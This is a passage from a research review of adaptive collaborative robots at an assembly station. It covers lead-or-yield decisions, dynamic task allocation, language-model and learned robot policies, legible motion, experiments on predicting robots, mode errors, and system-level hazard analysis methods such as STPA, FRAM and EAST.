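| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.7 seconds |

The robot should insist, insist once more if the person refuses, and then yield. Nikolaidis and colleagues' method also looks several steps ahead and accounts for the value of what an attempt reveals about the person.

In their experiments, teams performed significantly better with robots that adapted in this way than with robots that only followed the person, and people rated the two similarly for trust. Teams performed best with a robot that always insisted on its own goal, but people trusted it less. That robot's high score deserves little weight, because the experimenters had defined its goal as the best one. In a real workplace, a worker may have a good reason to resist the robot, such as noticing a crack in the part.

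In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied a team in which both partners could be wrong. Participants steered a simulated robot across a grid representing a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The person could identify slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog. The robot was 75% accurate everywhere, so it could help in the fog but was more likely than the person to be wrong in clear areas.

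In the first study, with 30 participants, the robot used fixed rules to decide when to intervene. Teams scored highest when it took control, but most participants' least favourite version was the one that took control without explanation. They preferred a robot that stopped them and gave a reason, although the explanations did not significantly improve scores. In the second study, with 28 new participants, the robot estimated how likely each person was to comply and simulated the consequences before intervening. Teams scored higher with this version than with the fixed rules, and 68% of the participants whose data Natarajan and colleagues analysed liked it best.

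Each person played only two rounds with each version, and Natarajan and colleagues say that some of the comparisons had too few participants to give much confidence. Still, the two lines of research suggest that the robot should usually yield unless it has better information about the decision at hand, the benefit of leading outweighs the harm from a disagreement, and the person is reasonably likely to follow. Willingness to follow is not enough, since an obliging worker will also follow a robot that is wrong.

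### Dividing the remaining work

Besides choosing whether to lead or yield in a single disagreement, a robot can reconsider who should do each of the remaining tasks. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for this, which it calls dynamic role allocation. Traditional function allocation gave people the tasks that needed judgement and machines the repetitive or dangerous ones, and the division stayed the same throughout the job. Dynamic methods update the division according to the state of the worker, the robot and the task.

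Rule-based methods use explicit limits. One system in the review scores the worker's posture, gives a task to the robot when the score passes a safe level, and reorders the work so that strenuous tasks don't follow one another. Such rules are easy to read, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of.

Optimization methods give each possible assignment a score and look for the combination with the lowest total that keeps the steps in the required order. At the gearbox station, suppose that turning over a heavy housing takes the worker 8 seconds and the arm 12. The software adds a penalty to the worker's time of 10 seconds multiplied by the worker's fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a fatigue of 0.2, the worker's score is 10, so the worker keeps the task. At 0.6 it is 14, so the task goes to the arm. The assignment switches at 0.4, and near that point a small error in the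 fatigue estimate could make the task pass back and forth, which would frustrate the worker. One scheduler in the review includes a penalty for switching, which should reduce this problem.

Real stations have many tasks and several factors to weigh, including time, posture, workload, quality and the worker's preferences. The search can become too slow to repeat during work, so some systems divide the job into smaller problems and solve each one when its tasks become available. One such system lets the worker reject an assignment through an augmented-reality display, and repeated rejections make the software less likely to propose that assignment again.

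Learning-based methods estimate the costs from experience. In one system, the robot learns what its partner can do from how earlier tasks turned out, then gives each new task to whichever of the two it expects to do better. Another system treats the work as a game in which the robot aims for a short cycle time and the person for low stress, which the system estimates from heart signals. Lagomarsino and colleagues found fewer learning-based methods than rule-based or optimization ones, but expect the learning-based share to grow because these methods can adjust to individuals.

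All of these methods need someone to decide how many seconds of production a given amount of fatigue is worth. In the gearbox example, lowering the penalty from 10 to 5 would leave the heavy housing with the worker until fatigue reached 0.8. Choosing the penalty is a decision about working conditions, even if it looks like a technical setting. Many systems also depend on estimates that are hard to check. For example, a raised heart rate may mean that the robot is too fast or that the worker has just climbed the stairs.

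### Language models and learned robot policies

The methods described so far need a list of possible goals, actions and costs. Writing that list is slow, and the robot cannot respond well to anything outside it. Foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, can reduce this dependence on a list. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe three ways of using them in planning.

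In the most direct approach, the model produces the steps. It might take a video of someone assembling a product, together with spoken instructions, and write a program for the robot. In a second approach, the model translates an instruction into a formal goal, and a conventional planner uses a list of permitted actions and their effects to work out how to reach it. In a third, the model revises an existing plan when the worker asks for a change.

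These approaches let a worker adjust the robot in ordinary language. In one system in the review, a person could say "I have a headache", and the language model added new subgoals and raised the penalty for assigning that person any task likely to make the headache worse. A programmer would probably not have included a rule for headaches. The system also shows how a language model can work with explicit allocation, since an engineer can still read the changed penalties.

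A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. It is a learned policy, often trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions that people demonstrated in similar situations. Nobody has to write down a list of goals or a task tree. It could in principle learn to pass a shaft when a worker's hand opens, without separately calculating what the worker wants.

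Lagomarsino and colleagues criticise behaviour cloning because the network learns which action went with which image, but not the purpose of the action or the constraints on it. A small error may also move the arm into a position that no demonstration covered. The next action is then likely to be worse, so errors can build up. Larger datasets cover more situations, but Lagomarsino and colleagues note that even models trained on data from many kinds of robot remain tailored to particular robots, tasks or environments.

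The approaches differ in what an engineer can read after the robot does something unexpected:

| Step | Goal inference with an explicit plan | Language model with a conventional planner | Vision-language-action policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating intention | A probability for each listed goal | The goal that the model wrote, but no rule that produced it | Often no separate estimate |
| Planning | The task structure and the costs | The plan, the permitted actions and their effects | Often no separate plan |
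| Choosing the response | The threshold and the value that passed it | The rules for carrying out the plan | The movement command, but no rule that produced it |

The explicit systems are only partly transparent. The connector robot used a neural network to find the person's joints, and Mokhtar and colleagues used learned networks to track, forecast and classify the movements of the puzzle pieces. But a person could check the results those networks passed on, such as the position of a wrist or the predicted destination of a piece. The rule for a wrong placement relied on counting, so a part of the shape that needed one small triangle and already had one could not take the other. A policy that goes straight from images to movement does not have to produce checkable results along the way. Engineers can record its inputs and outputs and test it repeatedly, but they may have no number to inspect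 like the 0.88 in the worked example, and no threshold to raise like the 0.8.

Robots that use language models have a related problem with unclear instructions. If a worker says "be careful with that", the robot has to work out which object the worker means and what being careful involves. A goal-inference robot that gave each of two objects a probability of 0.5 would wait, because neither passes its threshold. Lagomarsino and colleagues warn that foundation models often answer overconfidently in ambiguous situations instead of asking for clarification. A developer can require the model to ask when its uncertainty is high, but this works only if the model's measure of its own uncertainty is reliable, which they list as an open problem.

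## Can a person predict a robot that adapts to them?

The worker and the robot each try to predict what the other will do. A worker who predicts well can move a hand out of the way before the cover arrives, or start on the next housing because the arm will soon be busy elsewhere. Adaptation can make this harder because the arm's next action depends partly on the worker's own movements. People can probably anticipate an adaptive robot if it responds in a simple, consistent way to something they can see, but they probably do worse if it acts on estimates they cannot see. The evidence is thin, though, because few experiments have checked whether people's predictions were right.

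### Predictable motion and legible motion

If workers know what a robot arm is reaching for, they need to know how it will get there; otherwise, they need to find out what the goal is. Dragan and colleagues showed in 2013 that these two needs can call for different movements. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable motion as the motion an observer would expect, given the goal, and legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. It compares the difference to handwriting. Friends who open someone's diary expect the usual scrawl, so it is predictable even if they struggle to read it.

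Both definitions use a cost, C, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimize. The simplest choice is the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Legibility runs the inference the other way. The observer sees part of the path and judges how probable each goal is, by the same comparison of detours that a robot can use to infer a person's goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures legibility at any moment as the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual goal. An engineer can score a whole movement by averaging that probability over time, using a weight w(t) that shrinks as the movement continues, so that early clarity counts most:

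Legibility(path) = ∫ P(actual goal | path up to t) w(t) dt ÷ ∫ w(t) dt

An example with two adjacent parts bins shows how the properties can conflict. Suppose the bins are 60 centimetres in front of the gearbox arm, one 10 centimetres left of its centre line and the other 10 centimetres right. The arm is heading for the right-hand bin. It can go straight there, or first swing out to the right and then come back. The table uses a cost of 10 per metre of path and scales predictability so that the straight path scores 1.

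| Path to the right-hand bin | Length | Probability of the right-hand bin, 30 cm out | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61 cm | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Via a point 20 cm right of the centre line | 68 cm | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Via a point 30 cm right of the centre line | 78 cm | 0.80 | 0.17 |

If the arm takes the straight path, a worker can hardly tell halfway through the movement which bin it is heading for. The moderate swing makes the goal much clearer, but it would surprise someone who already knew the goal and expected a direct movement. The wider swing adds little clarity and is far less predictable. If the bins were at opposite ends of the bench, the straight path would be both predictable and legible.

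*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found a similar limit to people's tolerance for exaggeration. Exaggerated movements made the robot's goal significantly easier to read up to a point, beyond which people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. Some exaggeration still seems worthwhile in joint work. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, and that motion planned without regard to the observer could harm coordination.

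These formulas depend on how well the assumed cost function matches what the observer expects, and different observers may expect different things. A new worker may expect the shortest path, while an experienced one knows that the arm always lifts parts over the fixture first. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out that even when the robot's goal is clear, jitter or abrupt replanning can violate a person's expectations. Replanning is a particular problem with adaptive robots. A clear movement towards the right-hand bin misleads the worker if the software switches to the left-hand bin halfway.

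### What the partners need from each other

Legibility concerns single movements, but a worker and an arm depend on each other throughout a job. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for working out what this interdependence requires, under three headings: observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability, which here includes legibility, means each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning. Directability means each partner can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

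The method breaks a job into steps and gives each partner a colour for each step. For the partner performing the step, green means able to do it, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means partly able, and red means unable. For the supporting partner, orange means that help is essential, yellow that it would improve reliability, green that it would improve efficiency, and red that no help is possible. At the hypothetical gearbox station, an analysis of closing the gearbox might look like this:

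| Step | Arm, performing | Worker, supporting | What the station needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the gears mesh | Orange: detects a jam but not a poor mesh | Orange: has to check by touch | A way for the worker to tell the arm that the gears are good |
| Choose when to bring the cover | Yellow: guesses from the worker's hands | Yellow: can correct a bad guess | A warning before the arm moves, and a quick way to hold it back |
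| Seat the cover | Yellow: sometimes catches the edge | Yellow: can nudge the cover | A clear view of the edge, and an arm that gives way to a push |
| Drive the bolts | Green | Red: cannot usefully help | A signal that the arm has finished |

A designer would then repeat the analysis with the worker doing the task and the arm supporting, because the arm might detect a jam that a tired worker missed.

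Adaptation matters most in the second row. If the arm brought the cover only when the worker pressed a button, it would not need to guess, and the worker would not need a warning. Letting the arm guess may save time, but it creates a new dependency because the worker now has to know what the arm has guessed. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog finds a safe path, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

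Johnson and colleagues used their method in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid. For the task of picking up a hose, the team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a script, but the replayed grasp often failed. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then showed the operator each step before the robot carried it out, but an operator who saw a problem coming could only abort and start a new script.

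The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the team recovered every time. It won the competition, although that cannot show how much the design method contributed. The hose task shows that predicting a robot is of limited use to someone who can't change what it will do.

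### Why adaptation might help or hurt

The first argument against adaptation is that the worker cannot see the numbers the robot acts on. In the earlier example with trays of shafts and bolts, a centimetre or two of hand movement could raise the estimated probability that the worker is reaching for a shaft from 0.79 to 0.82, past the robot's threshold of 0.8. Two movements that feel the same to the worker can therefore produce different responses from the arm. Some inputs are even harder to notice, such as the trust scores that changed the recycling robot's speed.

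When the worker and the robot both learn, the worker's predictions can get worse. Suppose the worker notices that the arm brings the cover as soon as the left hand leaves the housing, and starts withdrawing that hand early to save time. The software then records several cases in which the hand left before the gears were ready, and makes the arm wait longer. The worker's rule was correct at first, but it stopped being correct because the software adapted to the worker's use of it. With a fixed arm, experience would only have improved the worker's predictions.

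The opposing view is that a worker may find a fixed robot hard to predict even if an engineer finds it easy. At a busy bench, the worker has to remember the sequence and keep track of the arm's place in it while concentrating on the gears. If the worker falls behind, the arm still arrives on schedule. The worker doesn't need to keep track this way if the arm never brings the cover while a hand is in the housing. The worker may not know when the cover will arrive, but knows it won't arrive too soon and can delay it by keeping a hand in the housing.

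I think these arguments mostly apply to different robots.

The argument for adaptation applies to an arm that follows a stable rule based on something the person can see, such as a hand in the housing, while the argument against it applies to an arm that acts on estimates the person cannot see or keeps changing its rule.

### What happened in experiments

In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the same robot arm. One kept a constant speed and path. The other slowed in steps as a person came closer, down to 30% of full speed, and steered around anyone within 40 centimetres. Sixteen people recruited at a university worked with each version, building a small Lego model beside the arm and then handing it the model.

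Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the adaptive arm. They reported significantly less mental workload with it, and on a scale from confusing to clear they rated it 2.1 on average, compared with 1.2 for the fixed arm. Only two participants mentioned predictability. One liked the predictability of the fixed arm because its speed and path stayed the same. The other felt more comfortable with the adaptive arm because it was more predictable. They may have meant different things, since the fixed arm's path was easier to foresee, while the adaptive arm could be relied on to keep its distance.

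The adaptive arm ran at about two thirds of the fixed arm's speed on average, so people may simply have preferred a slower robot. Both versions collected the model after exactly 35 seconds, and an on-screen timer counted down to that moment. Adaptation therefore never changed the timing of the event participants most needed to anticipate. Hostettler and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the arm's next movement.

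In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021), van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which leadership was less settled. Eighteen students each crossed a field four times while holding a heavy mobile robot on a leash. Only the robot had information about where bonus objects were hidden, and only the person could judge the route and distance to the finish. The pair lost a point every second and gained ten for each object, so it made sense for each partner to lead some of the time. The robot followed when the person pulled the leash tight and went after the objects when the leash was loose.

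The researchers identified 34 types of interaction in the videos. Ten were stable situations, such as the robot leading. Seventeen were sudden adaptations, five were gradual adaptations, and two were negotiations in which the partners made several short adjustments in a row. Unexpected actions by the robot could trigger a sudden change of leadership. In one case, the robot drove over a participant's feet, and the participant immediately took over the robot's job of searching for objects. But people gradually learned to predict the robot, and their ratings of how fluently they worked with it rose significantly over the rounds.

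This is some evidence that people can learn to anticipate a robot that responds to them, at least when the rule is simple and they can feel its input through a leash. The experiment provides little evidence about a robot that learns at the same time, because a human operator, standing in full view on the field, steered the robot according to fixed rules. The ratings also measured how the collaboration felt, which may differ from how well people could predict the robot.

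In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people predict a robot's next action. In an online study, they showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked whether it would turn left, turn right, go straight, let a pedestrian go first, stop or do something else. With no signal from the robot, about 14% of predictions were correct, no better than choosing one of the six answers at random. Accuracy rose to about 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or made other expressive movements, 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with text.

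People's confidence did not reflect their accuracy. With no signal, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, though most of their answers were wrong. With expressive movements, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the signals. A worker who calls a robot predictable may therefore be wrong about what it will do, and researchers who collect only ratings would miss this.

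The figures for speech and text need some caution because those signals named the action, as in "TURNING LEFT". The viewers also only had to watch, and the robot did not adapt to them. A better test for adaptive robots would be to interrupt people at random moments while they worked beside one and ask them what it was about to do. Zhou and Wachs used a similar method with recordings of surgeons. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether workers' predictions improve with experience or become less accurate as the robot changes.

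### Mode errors and automation surprises

A wrong prediction is especially risky when the worker acts on it. A mode is a state that determines how a machine responds to an input, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. Automation surprise is a broader term for an automated system doing something its user did not expect, often because the system changed mode by itself or reacted to an input the user had not noticed. Much of the early research on these surprises concerned aircraft cockpits, where an autopilot can change mode without a direct command from the pilot.

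Suppose the gearbox arm has one mode for working on its own and another for being guided by hand. In guidance mode, it stays wherever the worker pushes it. In working mode, it treats a push as an obstruction, pauses, and then continues towards the housing. A worker who wrongly thinks the arm is in guidance mode might push it aside and reach into the housing just as the arm starts to come back.

Adaptive robots that choose the mode by estimating what the person wants make this kind of error more likely, because the estimate can be wrong. The connector robot's estimates often were. A mode label on a screen would help only if the worker looked at it before touching the arm.

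Gradual adaptation can be even harder to notice because there is no clear switch. In Hostettler and colleagues' experiment, five of the 16 participants said they had not consciously noticed any adaptation during the Lego task. The researchers had explained it and let them try it beforehand, but the task absorbed their attention. Missing the adaptation did no harm when the arm was slowing down for them, but it could matter much more if the arm sped up or started following the worker's hand. The researchers did not count mode errors, so their results do not show how often such misunderstandings would lead to a wrong action.

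### Making the robot's intentions clear

A robot can move in a way that reveals its estimate of what a person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested this with a robot that inferred a person's goal while the two shared control of a movement. When the robot's motion made the inferred goal clear, people put in 27% less effort, apparently because they could see that it had guessed correctly and let it continue. Average task time rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. If the gearbox arm spends 20 seconds of each cycle moving, the same increase would add 2.4 seconds, offsetting most of the 2.8 seconds that anticipation could save at most in the earlier example.

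Motion needs no extra equipment or shared language, and research reviewed in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) links legible motion to greater comfort, trust and perceived safety. But legible motion only works if the person is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people and a robot passing in a hallway, examines distraction and what the motion should reveal, such as the robot's destination or the side on which it will pass. Distraction is a serious problem at a gearbox station because a worker who is meshing gears will probably be looking at them instead of the robot.

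Speech can reach a worker who is looking elsewhere, but the recycling plant was too noisy for it, and workers would soon tire of hearing the arm announce every movement. Text was the most accurate signal in the video study, but the worker has to look at the display and understand the language. Lights don't require knowing a language, but people have to learn what they mean. Trained workers would probably do better with them than the online viewers did. Combining signals may not help much, since Cohen and colleagues found that people were no more accurate with combined signals than with a single explicit one.

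A projector could mark the spot on the bench where the arm will go next, close to where the worker is already looking. Johnson and colleagues' operators had a similar aid on their screen, a virtual arm that showed the position the robot would take, in green if the robot could reach it and in red if it could not. They used it for 99% of their arm commands in the hose task. But those operators chose each position before the robot moved. With an adaptive arm, a projected mark is only a forecast, and the worker's hands may cover it. If the arm changes its plan after the worker has relied on the mark, the worker may be worse off than with no mark.

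### When an opaque robot does better

A team can also perform worse when its robot reveals more information. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studied teams in which the person does not know what the robot can do. A transparent robot chooses actions that reveal its ability, while an opaque robot acts the same way whatever its ability.

One of their examples shows why opacity can be the better choice. A person and a robot share control of a position on a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6. They earn one point if they finish at 0 and two points if they finish at 2. In each of five steps, the person can move the position by 0.2 and the robot by 0.1. A capable robot can move either way, but a limited one can only move towards 0. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

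The pair can reach 2 only if both partners move towards it at every step. The person expects an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points from committing to that attempt, and a certain 1 point from heading for 0. A capable robot could show its ability by moving towards 2, but a person who learns slowly would turn back before being convinced. Both kinds of robot therefore do best by heading for 0, so the person learns nothing about the robot's ability. In simulations, this opacity was the best choice more often when interactions were short or people learned slowly.

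Sagheb and colleagues then had 13 people build block towers with a robot arm. A capable version of the arm could pick up any block, and a limited version could pick up only the small ones. People correctly identified which version they were working with 75% of the time when it behaved transparently, but only 48% of the time when it behaved opaquely, about the same as guessing. Yet they scored higher with the opaque robot and liked the two about equally. In an online experiment, 30 people who shared control of a simulated car also scored higher overall with the opaque robot.

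Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the opaque robot's consistency may explain the result with the towers. It chose the same blocks whatever its ability, so people may have found its next action easier to predict even though they knew less about it. The scoring also favoured consistency, because the team gained half a point when both partners chose the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. In the simulations, longer interactions favoured transparency, and a factory worker may spend months beside the same arm.

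### Limiting how fast the robot changes

If consistency helps people predict a robot, engineers could restrict how it adapts. They could let the gearbox arm change tasks only between steps, or require it to finish an announced movement or stop rather than switch to another. The arm could change speed gradually, and the software could update its learned rules only at the start of a shift, when someone could explain the changes to the worker. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty grows, and that it yield or ask for clarification if its motion cannot resolve the ambiguity.

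These limits are sensible, but they rest more on reasoning than on experiments. Hostettler and colleagues suspect that sudden changes affect people differently from gradual ones, but leave the question to future research. The limits also reduce the benefit of adapting. An arm that has to finish fetching a cover after the worker has turned to another job makes a wasted trip, and one that updates its rules only once a shift will repeat a wrong prediction until the shift ends. None of these limits should delay a protective stop, because a worker who has misjudged the arm needs it to stop at once.

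## What becomes unpredictable when people, robots and other equipment affect one another?

A protective stop keeps the worker safe for the moment, but it also delays the gearbox, and the rest of the station responds. The scheduling software may change the order of jobs, the mobile robot may fetch different parts, and the worker may start to hurry. Each response can be sensible, yet the station can still fall further behind, with the worker leaning across a moving arm. This is an example of emergence, in which the parts of a system produce an outcome through their interactions even though none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes a safety handbook that applies this idea to accidents, which can result from unsafe interactions between components that all work.

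### A late delivery at the gearbox station

Suppose a pallet blocks the mobile robot's usual route, and the robot takes a longer one. The shafts reach the bench 20 seconds late.

| What happens | Why it is reasonable | What it feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| The mobile robot arrives late. | It steered around an obstacle. | The worker's tray is empty, so the worker looks for shafts elsewhere. |
| The worker reaches across the bench to a reserve tray beside the bolts. | It saves waiting. | The camera tracks a hand moving towards the bolts. |
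| The arm infers that the gears are in, starts to bring the cover, and slows because the hand is close. | The worker usually lays out bolts when the gears are in, and slowing protects the hand. | The cover hangs in the worker's way, and the step overruns. |
| The scheduling software moves another model forward. | The current job is late. | The arm has a new target, and the mobile robot has a new list, so the next shafts come later still. |
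| The worker hurries. | The station is behind. | Faster, less regular movements cause more wrong guesses and more slowing. |

The last row leads back to the third, so the chain can continue after the shafts have arrived. An engineer who later checked the records would find no fault in any machine.

Dynamic role allocation could add another feedback loop. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that can take the lead when it estimates that the person is performing poorly. At the gearbox station, a worker who made mistakes because they were rushing might lose the lead to the arm and have to adjust to a new role while already behind.

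Whether hurrying helps depends on two quantities. Let r be the share of the delay that the worker recovers on the next gearbox by hurrying, and c the share that hurrying adds through wrong guesses and slowing:

next delay = (1 − r + c) × current delay

Suppose r is 0.3. If the arm doesn't react to the worker's haste, c is zero, and a 20-second delay shrinks to 14 seconds after one gearbox and about 3 after five. If c is 0.4, the delay grows to 22 seconds after one gearbox and about 32 after five, even though the worker makes the same effort.

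An engineer could not find c by testing the arm with a calm worker, because c arises only when a hurried person works beside this particular arm. A real delay would not grow forever, since people can move only so fast and somebody would eventually intervene. But when r and c are close, a small change in the arm's software could turn a delay that fades into one that grows. A worker may also realise that fast hands slow the arm and start to move more calmly, which lowers c.

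### Why the worker and the arm are too small a unit

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes complexity by the number of variables in a problem and how much each depends on the others. By this measure, it ranks an assembly line as less complex than a military operation, which seems fair if the line's machines are fixed. An adaptive arm adds variables and makes them more dependent on one another, because the estimated goal, the worker's estimated fatigue and the order of jobs can all vary, and each can change the others.

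The paper also criticises the standard models of how people use automation because they include only one person and one machine. At the gearbox station, the worker, the arm, the mobile robot and the scheduling software can each influence the other three. A study of just the worker and the arm covers two of these 12 possible directions of influence.

Risk assessment has a similar gap. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) uses a definition of risk as a set of scenarios s, each with a probability p and a consequence x:

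R = {⟨s, p, x⟩}

The method then rates danger continuously from measurements such as the robot's speed and its distance from the person. This works well when the hand is near the cover, but the pallet and the new job order affect neither speed nor distance until the chain of events is well under way. R leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed, however likely, so an assessor first needs a way to find such scenarios.

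### Three ways to map a work system

Adriaensen and colleagues recommend three methods for this, all of which examine interactions as well as components.

STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, machines or organisations. Each controller sends control actions to the level below and receives feedback from it. It also relies on a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls, and problems arise when that model is wrong.

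For a new design, analysts usually continue with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on STAMP. They define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, mistimed, or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.

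The scheduling software's command to switch to another gearbox model is unsafe if it arrives while the worker's hands are in the open housing, and disruptive if the arm has already picked up the old model's cover. The software sends it anyway because its feedback includes the overrun but not the reason for it. A STAMP diagram would show this missing feedback. The remedy might be a rule that the software can't reorder jobs while a gearbox is open unless the worker agrees.

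The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from activities instead of controllers. The analyst describes each activity, or function, by up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. For fitting the shafts, the housing is the input, seated bearings are a precondition, the shafts are a resource, the work instructions are the control, the cycle target sets the timing, and meshed gears are the output.

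The late delivery disrupts the supply of a resource the worker needs, and the growing delay leaves less time. The worker may then finish late, or finish quickly with a poor mesh, and either result affects the next function, fitting the cover. FRAM does not treat this variation as an error in itself, because improvisations such as reaching for a reserve tray keep a station running on most days. The concern is functional resonance, where several variations reinforce one another. Keeping a few spare shafts within easy reach would probably reduce it here.

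Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) maps the tasks, the people and machines, and the information as separate networks and then combines them. At the gearbox station, the mobile robot's software may contain the new arrival time, but if no link carries it to the worker, the worker has to guess whether waiting is worthwhile. In a variant called the broken-links approach, an analyst can remove a link and trace which tasks suffer. The network would also show how many signals converge on the worker. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that designers often build technical components to handle many inputs at once, whereas a person may become overloaded.

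They consider STAMP particularly useful early in design because it leads to explicit constraints. They consider FRAM and EAST better at describing work that already exists. FRAM and EAST leave the choice of remedy to the analyst. In their basic forms, none of the three would give an engineer a value for c, but they would show where to look for it.

### A drilling robot with changing modes

Adriaensen and colleagues tried all three methods on a robot that combines an arm for heavy loads with a driverless base. The worker guides the arm by a pair of handles, which also act as an enabling device, a control that permits guided movement only while both hands hold it. To drill a row of holes in a concrete structure, the worker stands facing away from the base and holds the drill, which hangs from the arm overhead. The base follows the worker sideways from hole to hole.

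Adriaensen and colleagues assumed these conditions for the base:

| Condition | Travelling alone | Handling objects | Drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration mode | Off | On | On |
| Both hands on the handles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drill armed or active | No | No | Yes |
| Resulting behaviour of the base | Drives itself | Stays locked | Follows the worker sideways |

Handling and drilling differ only in whether the drill is armed. A worker who arms the drill while holding the handles therefore also frees the base to move, perhaps without realising it. Three on/off conditions allow eight combinations, and the table covers only three. It leaves out the case where a worker lets go with one hand while drilling, in which Adriaensen and colleagues intend the robot to enter a safe state. A designer would also have to decide what the robot does in the remaining cases.

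In the STAMP diagram, the handles connected to both the arm and the control of the base, so one physical action affected two subsystems. The diagram also helped the researchers consider how drilling dust could cover a safety sensor, which would make the safety controller stop the robot. Describing drilling alone took 23 functions in the FRAM model, where guiding the handles was only two steps away from every other group of functions.

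Adriaensen and colleagues used EAST to count the links between six groups of tasks. Mode management had five outgoing links, while no other group had more than two, so the effects of a wrong mode could spread widely. Arm handling and drilling had the most incoming links, nine and eight, which could make them bottlenecks for a person. The researchers conclude that a worker who doesn't understand mode management may experience an automation surprise even when every component works. They recommend clear feedback about the current mode and training in how the worker's own actions change it.

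An assessment that dealt only with collisions would cover how fast the robot moves, how close it comes to people and how hard it could hit them. It would probably include the danger of a base moving behind a worker's back, but would be less likely to show that the worker's own actions make the base move. A stop caused by dust would also count as a success, although repeated stops could delay the work and make the worker hurry. This narrow focus is common. In a review that Adriaensen and colleagues cite, work on avoiding contact made up 40.3% of the research on safety and ergonomics in industrial collaborative robotics from 2015 to 2018, and work on detecting contact or reducing its effects made up another 23.9%.

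The drilling study is evidence that the methods can be used on such a robot, but it is only weak evidence about the robot itself. The machine existed as a demonstrator, but Adriaensen and colleagues relied on public material, such as a press release and a video, and invented the operating conditions. They had no performance data and did not interview or observe operators. They also chose the drilling scenario for its coordination problems. The same researchers built all three models, so the models' agreement about modes does not count as three independent findings.

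The network scores have the same weakness, since they count links that the researchers chose to draw. Another team could divide the tasks differently and find a different centre of the network. One column of scores also appears to contain a copying error, because its values do not match the order of its ranks and the top two repeat those in another column. Adriaensen and colleagues call for fuller case studies. They also mention a comparison of STPA with EAST's broken-links approach that recommended more work on the reliability and validity of both. The drilling robot followed fixed rules. If it learned from the worker, the analysts would have to keep checking whether their diagrams still described it.

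Older methods are still useful. *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations Using Failure Mode* applied two of them to an industrial assembly case and found the combination promising for dynamic collaboration. Failure mode and effects analysis works upwards from the ways each part can fail, while bow-tie analysis starts with an unwanted event and traces its causes and consequences. At the gearbox station, these methods would work well for a broken sensor, but an analyst would have to think of the late-delivery chain as an unwanted event before using them to examine it.

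### Hazards in newer adaptive systems

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a clinical prototype whose two collaborative arms support patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't provide this support themselves because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors let the arms adjust to small movements.

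The researchers worked with clinicians and patient representatives to divide the procedure into eight stages. They first used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to check whether each step could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then used STPA to examine unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. For example, the radiographer might accept a posture before the patient has settled, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe rest position.

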